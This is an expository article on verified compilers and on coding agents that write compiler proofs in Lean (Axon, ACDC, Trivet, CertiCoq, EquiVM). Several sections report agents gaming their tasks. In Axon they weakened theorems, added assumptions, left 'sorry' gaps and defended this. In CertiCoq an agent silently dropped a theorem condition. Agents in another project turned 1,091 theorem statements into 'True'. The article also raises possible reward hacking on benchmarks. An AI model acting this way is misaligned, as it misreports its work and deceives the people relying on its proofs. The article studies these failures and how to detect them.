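The most common objection to CompCert is that the code it generates runs slower than code from ordinary compilers. According to the manual, it runs about 10% slower than GCC's code at the first optimization level, and the gap is larger for matrix calculations because CompCert does not optimize loops. In an early comparison on a small set of programs, it ran 12% slower than GCC's code at the second level.

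Leroy notes that developers of safety-critical software often turn optimization off and sometimes review the assembly code by hand. CompCert generates code that runs about twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized code, so these developers' programs would run faster if they switched.

Changing CompCert also takes a lot of work. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) gives the example of stack canaries, values that a program places on the stack to detect certain attacks. They are trivial to implement but not trivial to prove correct. In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, someone who appears to be a CompCert developer says that adding the integer type "long long" was painful because it created new cases throughout the compiler. Random tests later found cases the developers had missed, in which CompCert stopped with an internal error. The commenter also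 says that inlining took some work to prove correct, but that the proof then covered every use of it.

Verified checkers reduce this effort. Chamois-CompCert uses them for several optimizations, including reordering instructions to suit the processor. A developer can change such an optimization without changing the proof, as long as the checker can still verify the result. Otherwise, someone has to extend the checker and its proof, as Berard and Kreckel did for merged copies.

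The third objection is that steps at both ends of compilation are unproved. Some, such as preprocessing C files, have no mathematical specification, so nobody can state a theorem about them. But developers have reduced the gaps. CompCert now has a verified parser, and a commercial tool called Valex compares the executable with CompCert's assembly code. An extension called CompCertELF adds a verified assembler for x86 processors.

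CompCert is itself compiled, so its users have to trust the OCaml compiler that built it. CakeML, a verified compiler for a language related to OCaml, avoids this dependence. Its developers ran it on its own source code inside the proof assistant HOL4, which gave them a theorem about the resulting machine code.

Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that generating machine code directly from a proof assistant is necessarily safer than using OCaml's compiler. Direct generation removes much unproved software, but OCaml's compiler has had far more everyday use than a code generator that serves only a few projects, and such use exposes mistakes in how a compiler models the processor. They report that CakeML, too, had a bug on one type of processor because a number was too large for its instruction.

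## Axon, a compiler with certificates written by a coding agent

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a verified compiler that one person and a coding agent built in 34 days. Axon is much smaller than CompCert, which had taken about three person-years of expert work by 2009. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the compiler, the definition of the source language, the model of the processor and the correctness proofs, all in Lean. Rinard, who had proposed credible compilation in 1999, supervised the agent but did not read any code that a proof or a certificate check covered.

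Axon translates a small language inspired by Fortran into assembly code for 64-bit ARM processors. Variables hold integers, floating-point numbers or Boolean values, and arrays have one dimension. Programs can branch and loop but cannot define procedures. Rinard left out many features that make a language convenient for people, because an agent can manage without them. An agent can, for example, rewrite a Fortran program with multidimensional arrays to use only one-dimensional ones.

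### Proofs for the translation, certificates for the optimizations

Axon parses the source text into a syntax tree and flattens the tree into three-address code, an intermediate representation in which each instruction performs one operation. It then generates assembly code. The agent proved the flattening and the code generation correct once, for all programs.

The optimizations work on the three-address code and have no such proof. Each one produces a simulation certificate of the kind Marinov used, which a verified checker examines. If the checker rejects the certificate, Axon discards the optimized program and continues with the previous version.

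Rinard divided the work this way because translation steps change little once they work. Their proofs are long but routine, with a case for each construct in the language. Developers keep changing optimizations to make programs faster, and many optimizations depend on program analyses that are hard to verify. With certificates, a change to an optimization usually needs no new proof. The agent once suggested a new rule for choosing which variables to keep in memory when registers run out. It wrote the code within minutes, and performance improved by a factor of up to 1.85.

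As Rinard argued in his 1999 report, an optimization can be useful even while it has a bug. An early version of one pass moved constant assignments out of loops. It assumed that a variable assigned a constant in a loop has that value throughout the loop, which is false if the loop sets it to 3 in one place and 5 in another. The checker rejected the certificate for such a loop, but most loops don't assign different constants to the same variable, so the pass still worked for them.

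Three kinds of theorem cover the path from syntax tree to assembly code:

- Refinement: if the assembly program behaves in a certain way, the source program can behave in the same way. If it halts normally, the source program's variables and arrays have the same final values in both.
- Characterization: the assembly program can only halt normally, stop because of a division by zero, stop because of an array index out of bounds, or run forever.
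- Totality: if the source program is well formed, the compiler produces an assembly program. A well-formed program must pass the type checks, for example, and must not declare a variable twice.

The refinement theorems cover only the four behaviours in the second item, so the characterization theorem is needed to show that no others can occur. Totality rules out a compiler that rejects every program, which would count as verified under Leroy's definition. Axon can guarantee totality because it can skip any step that depends on a certificate, including register allocation. CompCert has to stop if its validator rejects an allocation, but Axon can leave the variables in memory.

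### What the agent wrote

The agent produced a first intermediate language on the first day. It added certificates and a checker on the second day, working from a prompt that sketched their structure and cited Rinard's 1999 report. Within a week it had proved the checker correct. It added arrays and floating-point numbers in the second and third weeks. Each new feature required changes throughout the compiler and its proofs. Searching for proofs took most of the agent's time, and it usually added new features well before it finished their proofs, so Axon was unverified for most of the project.

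| Part of Axon | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Theorems and proofs | 30,997 |
| All other code | 7,191 |
| – optimizations and certificate generators | about 1,350 |
| – certificate checker | about 1,000 |
| – parser | about 650 |
| – assembly printer | about 580 |
| – processor model | about 500 |
| – definition of the source language | about 200 |

The proof that the checker is correct takes up more than 4,500 of the 31,000 lines. The last four parts in the table have no proof and belong to the trusted computing base. Rinard looked through them and found them broadly plausible, but did not audit them rigorously.

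Tests caught the obvious bugs before the agent spent time on proofs. For example, to find the remainder of 17 divided by 5, the compiled code computes the quotient, 3, and then 17 - 3·5 = 2. An early version could store the quotient in the register that held 17, which would give 3 - 3·5 = -12. The proofs caught rarer bugs, such as one where a program copied a floating-point variable from memory to a register and the compiler generated no code for the copy. The correctness proof failed until the agent added the missing case.

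Rinard compared Axon with gfortran, the GNU Fortran compiler, on the Livermore benchmarks, a set of 24 numerical kernels from the 1980s. He adjusted the number of repetitions so that each optimized Axon program ran for about 20 seconds. These are four of the results, in seconds:

| Kernel | Axon, optimized | Axon, not optimized | gfortran -O0 | gfortran -O1 | gfortran -O2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
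| k01 (hydro) | 19.9 | 179.9 | 73.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| k03 (dot) | 20.1 | 58.6 | 27.6 | 14.7 | 18.7 |
| k18 (hydro 2d) | 19.6 | 210.5 | 53.4 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| k24 (find min) | 20.2 | 53.5 | 25.2 | 112.2 | 103.8 |

Axon's optimizations made the programs more than five times as fast on average. The optimized programs ran faster than gfortran's unoptimized code on 21 of the 24 kernels, but took on average 2.18 times as long as gfortran's code at optimization level 2. The agent attributed the largest gaps to register allocation, to bounds checks that the Fortran versions lack, and to gfortran's use of vector instructions. Axon's code was much faster than gfortran's on k24 because gfortran had replaced a branch with conditional-move instructions, each of which had to wait for the one before.

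Axon took between 0.4 and 103 seconds to compile with optimization, while gfortran took at most 0.14 seconds. Checking the certificate took about 90% or more of the optimization time for simple optimizations, but less than 2% for register allocation, the most complex one.

### The same optimizations, built both ways

In a second experiment, Rinard used Axon to measure how much work certificates save. He removed its optimizations, kept the checker, and had the agent build three optimizations twice, once with certificates and once with a full correctness proof. The first optimization removes unreachable code. The second extends the first to also remove dead assignments, whose values the program never reads. The third replaces variables with constants where their values are known in advance.

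| Task | Active time (h:min) | New tokens (millions) | Lines of code added | Lines of proof added | Supervisor's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable code, with certificates | 0:18 | 0.49 | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachable code, proved | 5:58 | 12.27 | 549 | 4,348 | 21 |
| Dead assignments, with certificates | 1:05 | 1.86 | 287 | 0 | 7 |
| Dead assignments, proved | 8:11 | 16.35 | 734 | 8,158 | 37 |
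| Constants, with certificates | 1:10 | 1.75 | 149 | 0 | 15 |
| Constants, proved | 9:40 | 17.86 | 1,079 | 6,131 | 59 |
| Updates to the checker | 3:55 | 7.04 | 157 | 791 | 24 |

The proved versions took 19.9, 7.6 and 8.3 times as much active time as the versions with certificates, and 25.0, 8.8 and 10.2 times as many tokens. Most of the extra work went into the proofs. The median prompt length was 42 characters.

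These ratios leave out the last row of the table, which covers updates to the checker. The checker rejected some correct certificates, for example when an instruction jumped to itself, and each change to the checker also required a change to its proof. With these updates included, the proved versions took only 3.5 to 4.3 times as much effort. Rinard regards the updates as an investment that benefits every optimization. This is reasonable for a compiler with many optimizations, but the lower ratios are fairer for one with only these three.

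Even the lower ratios leave out the work of building the original checker, which already existed when the experiment began. Its proof had about 4,500 lines, roughly as many as the agent needed to prove the removal of unreachable code correct. Counting only lines of proof, a checker would therefore save as much as it required after one or two optimizations.

The proved optimizations also ran more slowly. These are times in milliseconds for a small and a large program:

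| Program and optimization | Proved version | Optimizing, certificate version | Generating the certificate | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k01, constants | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| k18, constants | 4,127 | 24.9 | 3.8 | 401 |
| k01, unreachable code and dead assignments | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| k18, unreachable code and dead assignments | 607 | 4.2 | 136 | 396 |

The agent had chosen algorithms and data structures that were easy to prove correct, such as lists instead of hash tables. Its first analysis for finding dead assignments went through the whole program repeatedly until nothing changed. After Rinard intervened, the agent switched to a worklist, which holds only the instructions that still need checking. This made the analysis 137 times as fast on average but required updating the proof, and other slow choices remained. The versions with certificates needed no proofs about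 their algorithms, so the agent could use faster ones.

Their drawback was checking time. The checker has to test every invariant and transition in the whole program, however little an optimization changes, and simple optimizations finish so quickly that checking takes most of the time. With checking included, the certificate version of the constants optimization was faster than the proved version on 11 of the 24 kernels. For the combined removal of unreachable code and dead assignments, it was faster on only one, k18. The agent added a shortcut to the checker for common cases, which made checks more than three times as fast on average. Combining two optimizations under one certificate also saves time, because the checker then runs only once.

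Rinard recommends certificates for complex optimizations and proofs for simple ones. He also suggests using certificates while an optimization is still changing and proving the optimization correct once its design has settled.

### How the agent behaved on hard proofs

When a proof became difficult, the agent often tried to prove less than its instructions required. In the original Axon project, it weakened the conclusions of theorems, added assumptions to them, or left parts of a proof as "sorry", a Lean keyword that marks a gap. It then argued that this was acceptable. Rinard says essentially all of these attempts occurred on difficult proofs, and he thinks clearer prompts might have prevented some of them.

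In the comparison, the agent repeatedly limited what the proved optimizations did. At first it did not remove unreachable instructions but replaced them with halt instructions, so that it would not have to reason about changed jump targets. It also skipped the proof that its search for reachable code was correct and had the compiler check the result on each run instead. Its first version of dead-assignment removal handled only three of nine kinds of assignment. That version also removed an assignment only if the program never read the variable anywhere, which made the proof easier but missed most dead assignments. For example, in

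```
x := 1
x := 2
print x
```

the first assignment is dead, but the program does read x later, so this version would have kept both. Rinard had the agent remove these restrictions, which took several sessions.

At other times, the agent persisted too long in trying to prove a theorem that was very hard or even false, when adding a check elsewhere in the compiler would have been easier. For instance, some proofs about code generation became manageable once the certificates recorded the types of temporary variables. Asking the agent why it was stuck and whether another approach might work often led it to a better one.

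Lean helps catch some of these shortcuts. If the agent weakens a theorem that a later proof needs, the later proof will usually fail. A developer can also have Lean list the axioms behind a theorem, which reveals whether its proof relies on "sorry". *Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a later compiler project that checks the axioms behind every theorem it generates.

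But Lean cannot check whether a final theorem means what its readers think it means. For *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents translate CompCert's verified core from Rocq into Lean, starting with the definitions and theorem statements and leaving most of the proofs for later. The first audit found that 1,091 theorem statements had become "True". The files had compiled without errors, and an agent could have proved each of these statements in one line. The agents corrected them before the main work on the proofs began. Anyone who skips the proofs must therefore still read the final theorems and the definitions they use.

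### Testing the parts without proof

Rinard writes in the paper's abstract that the correctness proofs eliminate any need to audit or examine verified code. In *Paper*, a post to the newsgroup comp.compilers, Levine (2026) called the idea that nothing needs testing "a wee bit aggressive". Rinard's claim is narrower, since it covers only verified code and the paper recommends tests for the rest. But the agent had developed the compiler mainly against the 24 Livermore kernels, and it could have written code that worked for those programs and little else, which is a form of reward hacking.

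*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* describes ACDC, a system that looks for such problems. It generates random programs, records failures and gives them to an agent to repair. It then tests the repaired compiler with new random programs and repeats the process until the failures stop. A coding agent wrote the whole system, including the test scripts and the repair prompts.

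To test the processor model, ACDC generated short sequences of assembly instructions, ran each one on a real processor, and compared the result with the model's. In the first 30 minutes, 82% of the 8,200 sequences it tried exposed a defect. The 82% doesn't measure how often Axon miscompiled programs, because random code can combine instructions, registers and constants in ways the compiler never would. All the failures came from a few mistakes. For example, the printer that turns Axon's internal assembly code into text sometimes wrote the name of a fixed register instead of the one the program specified.

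To test the optimizations, ACDC generated source programs and checked for rejected certificates. The first set of 4,800 programs led to 13 repairs. A second set, which rearranged the variables in such programs, led to one more. A third set, which added or removed code without changing what the programs did, revealed no new problems.

| Part tested | Programs tried | Repairs | Parts repaired | Cost |
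|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor model and assembly printer | 12,800 | 5 | printer 3, model 1, both 1 | $19 |
| Optimizations and certificate checker | 13,956 | 14 | optimizations or their certificate generators 6, checker 8 | $149 |
| Parser and source-code printer | 31.8 million | 4 | parser 2, printer 2 | $5 |

The costs are based on Anthropic's published prices for the tokens used. The figure for the optimizations leaves out failed attempts.

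Only one of the 14 problems in the second row was an optimization that would have produced wrong code. The register allocator ignored assignments whose values the program never used, so it could put one of these values in a register that held a value the program still needed. The useless assignment would then overwrite the needed value. The checker had rejected these allocations, so this mistake could not have affected a compiled program.

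For all eight repairs to the checker, the agent also had to change the checker's correctness proof. The most expensive repair took 79 minutes and cost $44. The checker had rejected some certificates because they contained no information about parts of the program that can never run. The agent made the checker skip those parts and proved that it never skips code that can run.

In the last row, all of the first 13.8 million programs failed. The parser could not read the variable declarations that the printer produced, apparently because nobody had tested the two together. The agent fixed this and three other mismatches for about $5.

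*Automated Testing and Repair* reports no evidence of reward hacking in Axon or in the repairs. If the agent had fitted its code to the benchmarks, new programs should have kept failing in new ways. Instead, a few small repairs stopped the failures. This is good evidence against widespread reward hacking, but the later tests used the same generators as the earlier ones, or variants of them, and a coding agent had written those too. The tests could easily miss a problem that these generators seldom trigger.

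Counting rejected certificates can also make a repair look better than it is. In two cases, the agent stopped the compiler from attempting an optimization in certain situations instead of producing a better certificate. The rejections disappeared, but the programs ran no faster. The paper calls this a reasonable engineering decision because better certificates would have taken much more work.

### When the processor model is wrong

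One defect that ACDC found concerned comparisons of floating-point numbers. A computer stores such a number as a pattern of 64 bits. Axon's processor model compared the patterns as if they were signed integers:

| Number | Bit pattern (hexadecimal) | The same bits read as a signed integer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4000000000000000 | 4,611,686,018,427,387,904 |
| 1.0 | 3FF0000000000000 | 4,607,182,418,800,017,408 |
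| -1.0 | BFF0000000000000 | -4,616,189,618,054,758,400 |
| -2.0 | C000000000000000 | -4,611,686,018,427,387,904 |

This gives the right order for positive numbers but reverses the order for negative numbers, so -1.0 was less than -2.0 in the model. The model also treated 0.0 and -0.0 as different, although they are equal in floating-point arithmetic, and it mishandled NaN.

Lean had still accepted the correctness proofs. They relied on an axiom that linked floating-point comparison in the source language to comparison in the processor model, and Lean accepts axioms without proof. The refinement theorem therefore described a processor that puts negative numbers in the wrong order. A real ARM processor compares them correctly, so the compiled programs may often have behaved as intended, but the theorem did not guarantee it.

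The repair added a function that distinguishes the four possible results: less, equal, greater, and not comparable because of NaN. The agent changed the axiom to match and corrected how the printer wrote floating-point conditions. The repair took 36 minutes, cost $6.71, and required changing only 24 lines of proof.

Another mismatch between Axon's model and the hardware was known from the start. ARM processors have an instruction that multiplies two numbers, adds a third, and rounds only once, at the end. Axon's model rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. In decimal arithmetic with three significant digits, for example, 1.01·1.01 is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02. Subtracting 1.02 then gives 0, whereas a single rounding at the end gives 0.0001. One of Axon's optimizations replaces a multiplication and an addition with this instruction. Its certificates pass because the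 model treats the two versions as identical, although the real results can differ slightly. Rinard acknowledges the mismatch, and it is not among the five defects that ACDC repaired.

A third bug would have gone undetected even with a perfect model of the processor. Axon's register allocator used register x18, which macOS reserves on ARM computers. The hardware treats x18 like any other register, so the model allows programs to use it. Rinard discovered the bug when a test program produced a different result from its reference version. The assembler had caught the gap in CompCert's description of PowerPC, but this program ran and gave the wrong answer. Axon now checks that compiled programs don't use x18 or two other registers that the linker needs.

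### One author and a small language

Rinard invented credible compilation, supervised the agent, designed the comparison and wrote all three papers about Axon. No independent group has repeated the work. The comparison used one agent, which built each version only once, and Rinard notes that a different agent or supervisor might get other results. Repeating the comparison exactly would also be difficult, because his appendix prints the same opening prompt for both versions of the constants optimization. That prompt asks for certificates, so printing it for the proved version is presumably a copying mistake.

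The finding that certificates take less work than proofs agrees with Rideau and Leroy's experience with register allocation in CompCert, but the general size of the difference is uncertain. Rinard expects it to be larger for more complex optimizations, such as register allocation and lazy code motion, which moves calculations to avoid repeating them. In the Nexis project, Rinard and an agent later proved in Lean that lazy code motion is correct and that its results are optimal in certain respects. CompCert has only an unproved version of this optimization, with a verified validator. An agent can therefore prove at least one of the difficult cases, but the comparison of effort covers only the three simple ones. The Nexis intermediate language is even smaller than Axon's, with integers as its only values.

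Compilers suit a coding agent unusually well. Researchers have studied their correctness for decades, and Rinard thinks the agent's training data almost certainly included earlier verified compilers. Those compilers also handled C or ML, which are far more complex than Axon's language. His comparison of 34 days with the years that others spent therefore gives only a rough idea of how much time an agent saves.

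The Lean version of CompCert partly answers the objection about size. Wang and colleagues, including Rinard, built it in about six weeks, with one expert directing many agents in parallel. It covers the same C language as CompCert, and the agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list. However, the agents had CompCert's definitions, theorems and proofs to work from, while Axon's agent had to produce its own. Like CompCert, the Lean version checks each register allocation instead of proving the allocator correct.

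## Language models that write proofs about existing compilers

Axon's agent wrote both the compiler and its proofs, but a language model can also write just the proofs for a compiler that already exists. If the theorem is the right one, a mistake by the model can at worst leave a correct translation unproved. Three projects in 2026 produced such proofs for individual LLVM optimizations, for a complete compiler pass, and for individual compiled programs.

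### One LLVM transformation at a time

Trivet, a tool by Liao and colleagues, takes an LLVM function before and after a transformation and tries to prove or disprove in Lean that the new version refines the old one. Alive2 checks the same property with an SMT solver, but only for one bit width at a time and a limited number of loop iterations. A Lean proof can cover every bit width and any number of iterations. Trivet uses GPT-5.5, running as a coding agent, to write the proof.

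The model doesn't start from nothing. An ordinary program first writes a scaffold, which contains the theorem and a proof with gaps. It looks for operations that can cause undefined behaviour and splits the proof into cases according to whether they do. One of Liao and colleagues' examples looks like this for unsigned 8-bit numbers, where any sum above 255 is poison:

```
source                      compiled
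y := (b + 63) + a           z := a + b
assume y < 128
return y < 64               return z < 1
```

Both functions test whether a and b are 0. If the assumption is false, the source has immediate undefined behaviour. The scaffold distinguishes these cases:

| Case | Source | Left for the model to prove |
|---|---|---|
| a or b is poison | poison | nothing |
| b + 63 is above 255 | poison | nothing |
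| adding a gives a sum above 255 | poison | nothing |
| y is 128 or more | immediate undefined behaviour | nothing |
| none of these | ordinary value | a + b is at most 255; y < 64 exactly when z < 1 |

The first four cases follow from the definition of refinement, and the scaffold proves them automatically. In the last case, b + 63 + a is at most 255, so a + b is at most 192. Subtracting 63 from both sides of y < 64 gives a + b < 1.

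Trivet's actual theorem covers numbers of any width w, with w·w in place of 64. With 4-bit numbers, 4·4 wraps around to 0, and the two functions disagree when a and b are 0, so the proof needs the assumption. In its general form, the assumption requires y and w·w to have the same sign. The source violates it in this case, so the compiled function may return anything.

While the model works on the gaps, Trivet also has it look for a counterexample, in case the transformation is wrong. The model only needs to propose specific widths and inputs. Trivet evaluates both functions on them in Lean and, if refinement fails, builds the proof that it fails. In one example, the source returned 0, but the compiled function shifted a 2-bit number by two places and returned poison. The model gets up to five attempts, with Lean's error messages after each failure. Trivet stops as soon as Lean accepts a proof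 that the transformation is right or wrong.

A refinement proof must meet four conditions:

- Lean's kernel accepts it.
- It contains neither "sorry" nor the equivalent "admit".
- It uses only Lean's standard axioms.
- The two functions and the theorem are still the ones Trivet generated.

Axon's agent had tried several of the shortcuts that these conditions exclude, such as weakening a theorem.

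Trivet can also handle simple loops that the compiler replaces with code that has no loop. In one example, the source divides n by a, rounds down to get x, and counts how often it can subtract b from x. The compiled function divides n by a·b. For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, x starts at 33, the source subtracts 4 eight times, and 100/12 also rounds down to 8. The model has to find an invariant, here

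q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a·b)⌋,

where q is the number of subtractions so far and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. After three subtractions, x is 21 and q is 3, and 3 + 5 = 8. Necula and Lee had considered invariants the main obstacle to automatic proofs in 1996. GPT-5.5 found one that worked for all 14 correct loop transformations in the tests.

### Results and the value of the scaffold

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 74 correct and 74 incorrect transformations based on LLVM's public repository. It proved all the correct ones and refuted all but one of the incorrect ones. The exception replaces a loop, which adds x to a total n times, with the product x·n. This is incorrect because when x is poison and n is 0, the loop returns 0 without using x, but the product is poison. None of the model's five attempts gave Trivet a counterexample it could confirm, although Trivet did refute the same transformation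 for numbers of unspecified width.

Alive2 could take part only in the tests with fixed widths and no loops, with a limit of two hours each:

| Transformations | Trivet solved | Median time | Alive2 solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 correct, easy for Alive2 | 15 | 463 s | 15 | under 1 s |
| 15 correct, hard for Alive2 | 15 | 492 s | 5 | 941 s |
| 30 incorrect | 30 | 46 s | 29 | 0.1 s |

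Liao and colleagues deliberately included cases that are hard for Alive2 to decide within its usual ten-second limit, so the totals don't show how often developers would need Trivet. One of these cases replaces the test (x/y)·y ≤ x with "true". This is obviously correct for division that rounds down, but Alive2 failed to prove it for 32-bit numbers in two hours because its solver turns the arithmetic into a large circuit of individual bits, while Trivet proved it in under six minutes. A developer would do best to try Alive2 first and use Trivet when Alive2 times out or when the proof has to cover all widths.

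To measure what the scaffold contributes, Liao and colleagues also had the model write complete proofs without it. The costs and times below are averages over the cases that both versions solved:

| Task | Solved without scaffold | Solved with scaffold | Cost without / with | Minutes without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs, no loops | 47 of 60 | 60 of 60 | $13.23 / $1.47 | 51 / 12 |
| Refutations, no loops | 49 of 60 | 60 of 60 | $3.15 / $0.08 | 15 / 1 |
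| Proofs, loops | 12 of 14 | 14 of 14 | $12.70 / $2.93 | 49 / 25 |
| Refutations, loops | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 | $2.29 / $0.24 | 13 / 2 |

The model could therefore write most of these proofs unaided, but doing so would cost several times as much. Much of the saving comes from not using a language model for work that doesn't need one, such as the routine cases of undefined behaviour.

Trivet supports only integer operations, not memory access or floating-point numbers. Its users must trust the Lean description of LLVM's language, which Liao and colleagues extended for this purpose. Its proofs cover a transformation as written down, so LLVM's own code could still apply that transformation where its conditions don't hold.

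### A compiler pass proved from a template

A proof about a whole pass avoids that last problem. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, describes how Claude Code, with the model Claude Opus 4.6, proved a pass of CertiCoq correct. CertiCoq compiles programs written in Rocq's own language to C or WebAssembly. The pass converts a program to A-normal form, which gives every intermediate result a name:

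```
f (g x)    becomes    let y = g x in let z = f y in z
```

The theorem covers every well-formed source program. If the program finishes with some result, the converted program finishes with a matching one.

CertiCoq can instead use a pass that converts programs to continuation-passing style, where each function takes an extra argument, another function to call with its result. Human experts had spent several months proving that pass correct. A later attempt to prove the A-normal form pass correct by hand had stopped after about 1,200 lines. Claude Code first tried to complete this attempt and got stuck. Paraskevopoulou then had it start again and follow the finished proof of the continuation-passing pass, and this worked.

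The new proof took about 96 hours over five days, and the agent was active for about 63 of those hours. It has 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 for the proof it followed. Paraskevopoulou thinks the agent's proof is wordier than a human one, though parts of the argument are also more complex.

The agent received 114 prompts. Many were only instructions to continue or to do a particular part next, but some contained ideas. The proof by induction works only if the main theorem allows for arbitrary code after the converted expression, and the agent's first version did not. Two intermediate results can also share a name, as both parts of the pair (x, x) do, and Paraskevopoulou suggested how to prove that their values then agree. Near the end, Paraskevopoulou also corrected two proof commands by hand.

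The old proof didn't always help. The agent had the most trouble with the file that should have been easiest to adapt. It copied the old version and fixed one error message after another, which took 132 compilations. Paraskevopoulou suspects this was partly because the agent was prompted for "a similar file".

The old proof also showed that a program that runs forever still does so after conversion. Its method requires the converted program to take at least as many steps as the source. But under CertiCoq's rules for counting steps, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source and only two after conversion. The agent found this counterexample, but it had earlier removed the step requirement from the theorem without saying so. The change was discovered only during work on the top-level theorem. The finished proof does not cover programs that run forever.

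### A proof for each Ethereum contract

In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) have agents write a separate proof for each compiled program. The programs are smart contracts, which run on the Ethereum blockchain and often control large sums of money. A compiler turns each contract into bytecode for the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM). Deployed bytecode can't change, so one proof lasts as long as the contract. Contracts are also small, with at most 24 KB of bytecode.

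The framework, EquiVM, works without help from the compiler because its theorem relates only the bytecode, as a formal model of the EVM executes it, to a specification in a small language called Stele. A certifying compiler would record how the two correspond, and Necula's validator guessed it with fixed rules, but here the agent works it out from the bytecode. Stele takes as parameters the compiler choices that do matter, such as where a contract stores each variable. The method therefore works for many versions of the compiler for Solidity, the main contract language, and for a contract in another language, Vyper.

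The theorem applies to every call to the contract, from any starting state. The bytecode may run out of gas, the payment for computation, which cancels its changes. Otherwise, either the bytecode and the specification both abort, or the specification allows the bytecode's return value and final state of all accounts. The theorem does not cover gas consumption, event logs or error messages.

A script drafts the specification from the Solidity source, and an agent completes it and compares it with the bytecode. A mistake in the specification can make the proof fail but can't make a false claim about the bytecode provable. However, the specification describes what the contract does, not what it should do, so someone still has to check it for faults, which is easier than checking the bytecode. For a simple token contract, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou proved from the specification that the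 balances always add up to the total supply. The same then holds for the bytecode by the refinement theorem.

Agents proved 35 contracts in this way, compiled from 11,146 lines of source code. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou measured the cost for nine of them, all proved by GPT-6 Astra. Token counts are in millions, and cached input is text that the model had already processed in an earlier step:

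| Contract | Bytecode (bytes) | Lines of proof | New input | Cached input | Output | Active time | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | 3,865 | 19,879 | 2.5 | 88 | 0.5 | 6 h 09 min | 2 |
| LlamaLend Vault | 8,635 | 38,126 | 3.7 | 159 | 0.8 | 9 h 16 min | 1 |
| Safe | 11,874 | 58,986 | 7.9 | 293 | 1.4 | 18 h 14 min | 2 |
| Morpho Blue | 15,623 | 84,090 | 7.8 | 294 | 1.4 | 14 h 11 min | 1 |
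| EAS | 17,208 | 79,681 | 11.6 | 509 | 2.5 | 22 h 10 min | 2 |
| Comet | 18,599 | 155,651 | 13.3 | 437 | 2.4 | 25 h 40 min | 6 |
| MetaMorpho | 19,708 | 199,933 | 19.7 | 699 | 3.7 | 34 h 30 min | 5 |
| Uniswap v3 pool | 22,142 | 162,053 | 13.5 | 659 | 3.7 | 30 h 17 min | 1 |
| Uniswap v4 PoolManager | 24,009 | 145,336 | 14.7 | 622 | 3.4 | 27 h 09 min | 1 |

Together, the nine proofs used about 95 million new input tokens, 3.8 billion cached input tokens and 20 million output tokens. About 97% of the tokens were cached input, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. Preparing a specification took another one to five hours. All the work ran within one month on two subscriptions at $200 a month each. This flat price doesn't show what the same tokens would cost if billed by use.

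Four proofs needed only the initial prompt. Two others stopped because of a bug in the EVM model, which returned nothing when a program read 264 or more bytes of memory. The specification had the full data, so the model could not match it until the researchers fixed the bug.

Some theorems needed extra conditions. Comet's theorem has an upper limit on gas because, given more gas than any Ethereum block can supply, the bytecode aborts in a case where the specification succeeds. A condition in PoolManager's theorem, however, excludes behaviour that can occur. If a caller requests an extremely large number of stored values, a length calculation wraps around and the contract returns malformed data.

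Comparing the specification with the bytecode also exposed a known bug in the Solidity compiler that random tests had missed. When a contract replaces an array in storage, the code that clears the old data can stop immediately and leave the data in place. The bug affected EAS and MetaMorpho, and the researchers recompiled both with a fixed version of the compiler, so the proofs for these two contracts don't cover the bytecode in use. For five of the other contracts, the proved bytecode matches a deployed version apart from values set at deployment and, for Comet, a metadata hash.

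Users have to trust the EVM model and Lean's kernel. They must also trust Lean's compiler, because Lean runs some large computations in the proofs as compiled code and accepts the results as axioms. Trivet's rule about standard axioms would exclude such proofs.

### What each proof buys

| | Trivet | CertiCoq pass | EquiVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one proof covers | one transformation, for all inputs | every source program that terminates | one compiled contract |
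| Typical effort | 12–25 minutes, $1.50–3 | five days, 114 prompts | 6–35 hours, 3–20 million new input tokens |
| When someone must redo it | the transformation changes | the pass or its languages change | the source, compiler or settings change |

The proof of the CertiCoq pass needs no further work, however many programs the compiler translates. A contract proof uses about as many new tokens as Axon's agent used to prove a simple optimization correct for all programs, although the two projects used different models and may count tokens differently. That is a great deal of computation for one program, but it makes sense for Ethereum because contracts can't change and no fully verified compiler exists for their languages.

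Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou also measured how long an agent takes to repair a proof when the program changes. After each of four changes to the Safe contract's source code, the agent repaired the proof in 39 to 101 minutes. After a change to an optimizer setting, the repair took 28 minutes. Even that is too slow for software that developers rebuild many times a day. Lean also needs between 4 and 46 minutes to check each of the nine original proofs, whereas checking the proofs for Necula and Lee's packet filters took milliseconds.

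### How much depends on similar proofs

A model may have seen similar proofs during training, or may have access to them while it works. This affects how likely the model is to succeed with an unfamiliar compiler, but not whether a finished proof is valid.

None of the three studies measures overlap with the training data. The model's training data may well include Trivet's test cases, which are based on LLVM's public repository, and perhaps discussions of whether those cases are correct. It is less likely to include Lean proofs of them in Trivet's own format.

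The effect of having related proofs available is clearer. Paraskevopoulou says that the CertiCoq result depended on a complete proof of a closely related pass, an expert who could explain the connection, and a capable model. She considers it an open question whether the approach works if any one of these is missing. The agent's failure to complete the abandoned proof suggests that having a related proof as a template mattered, but this was a single trial and the agent also had a bad starting point.

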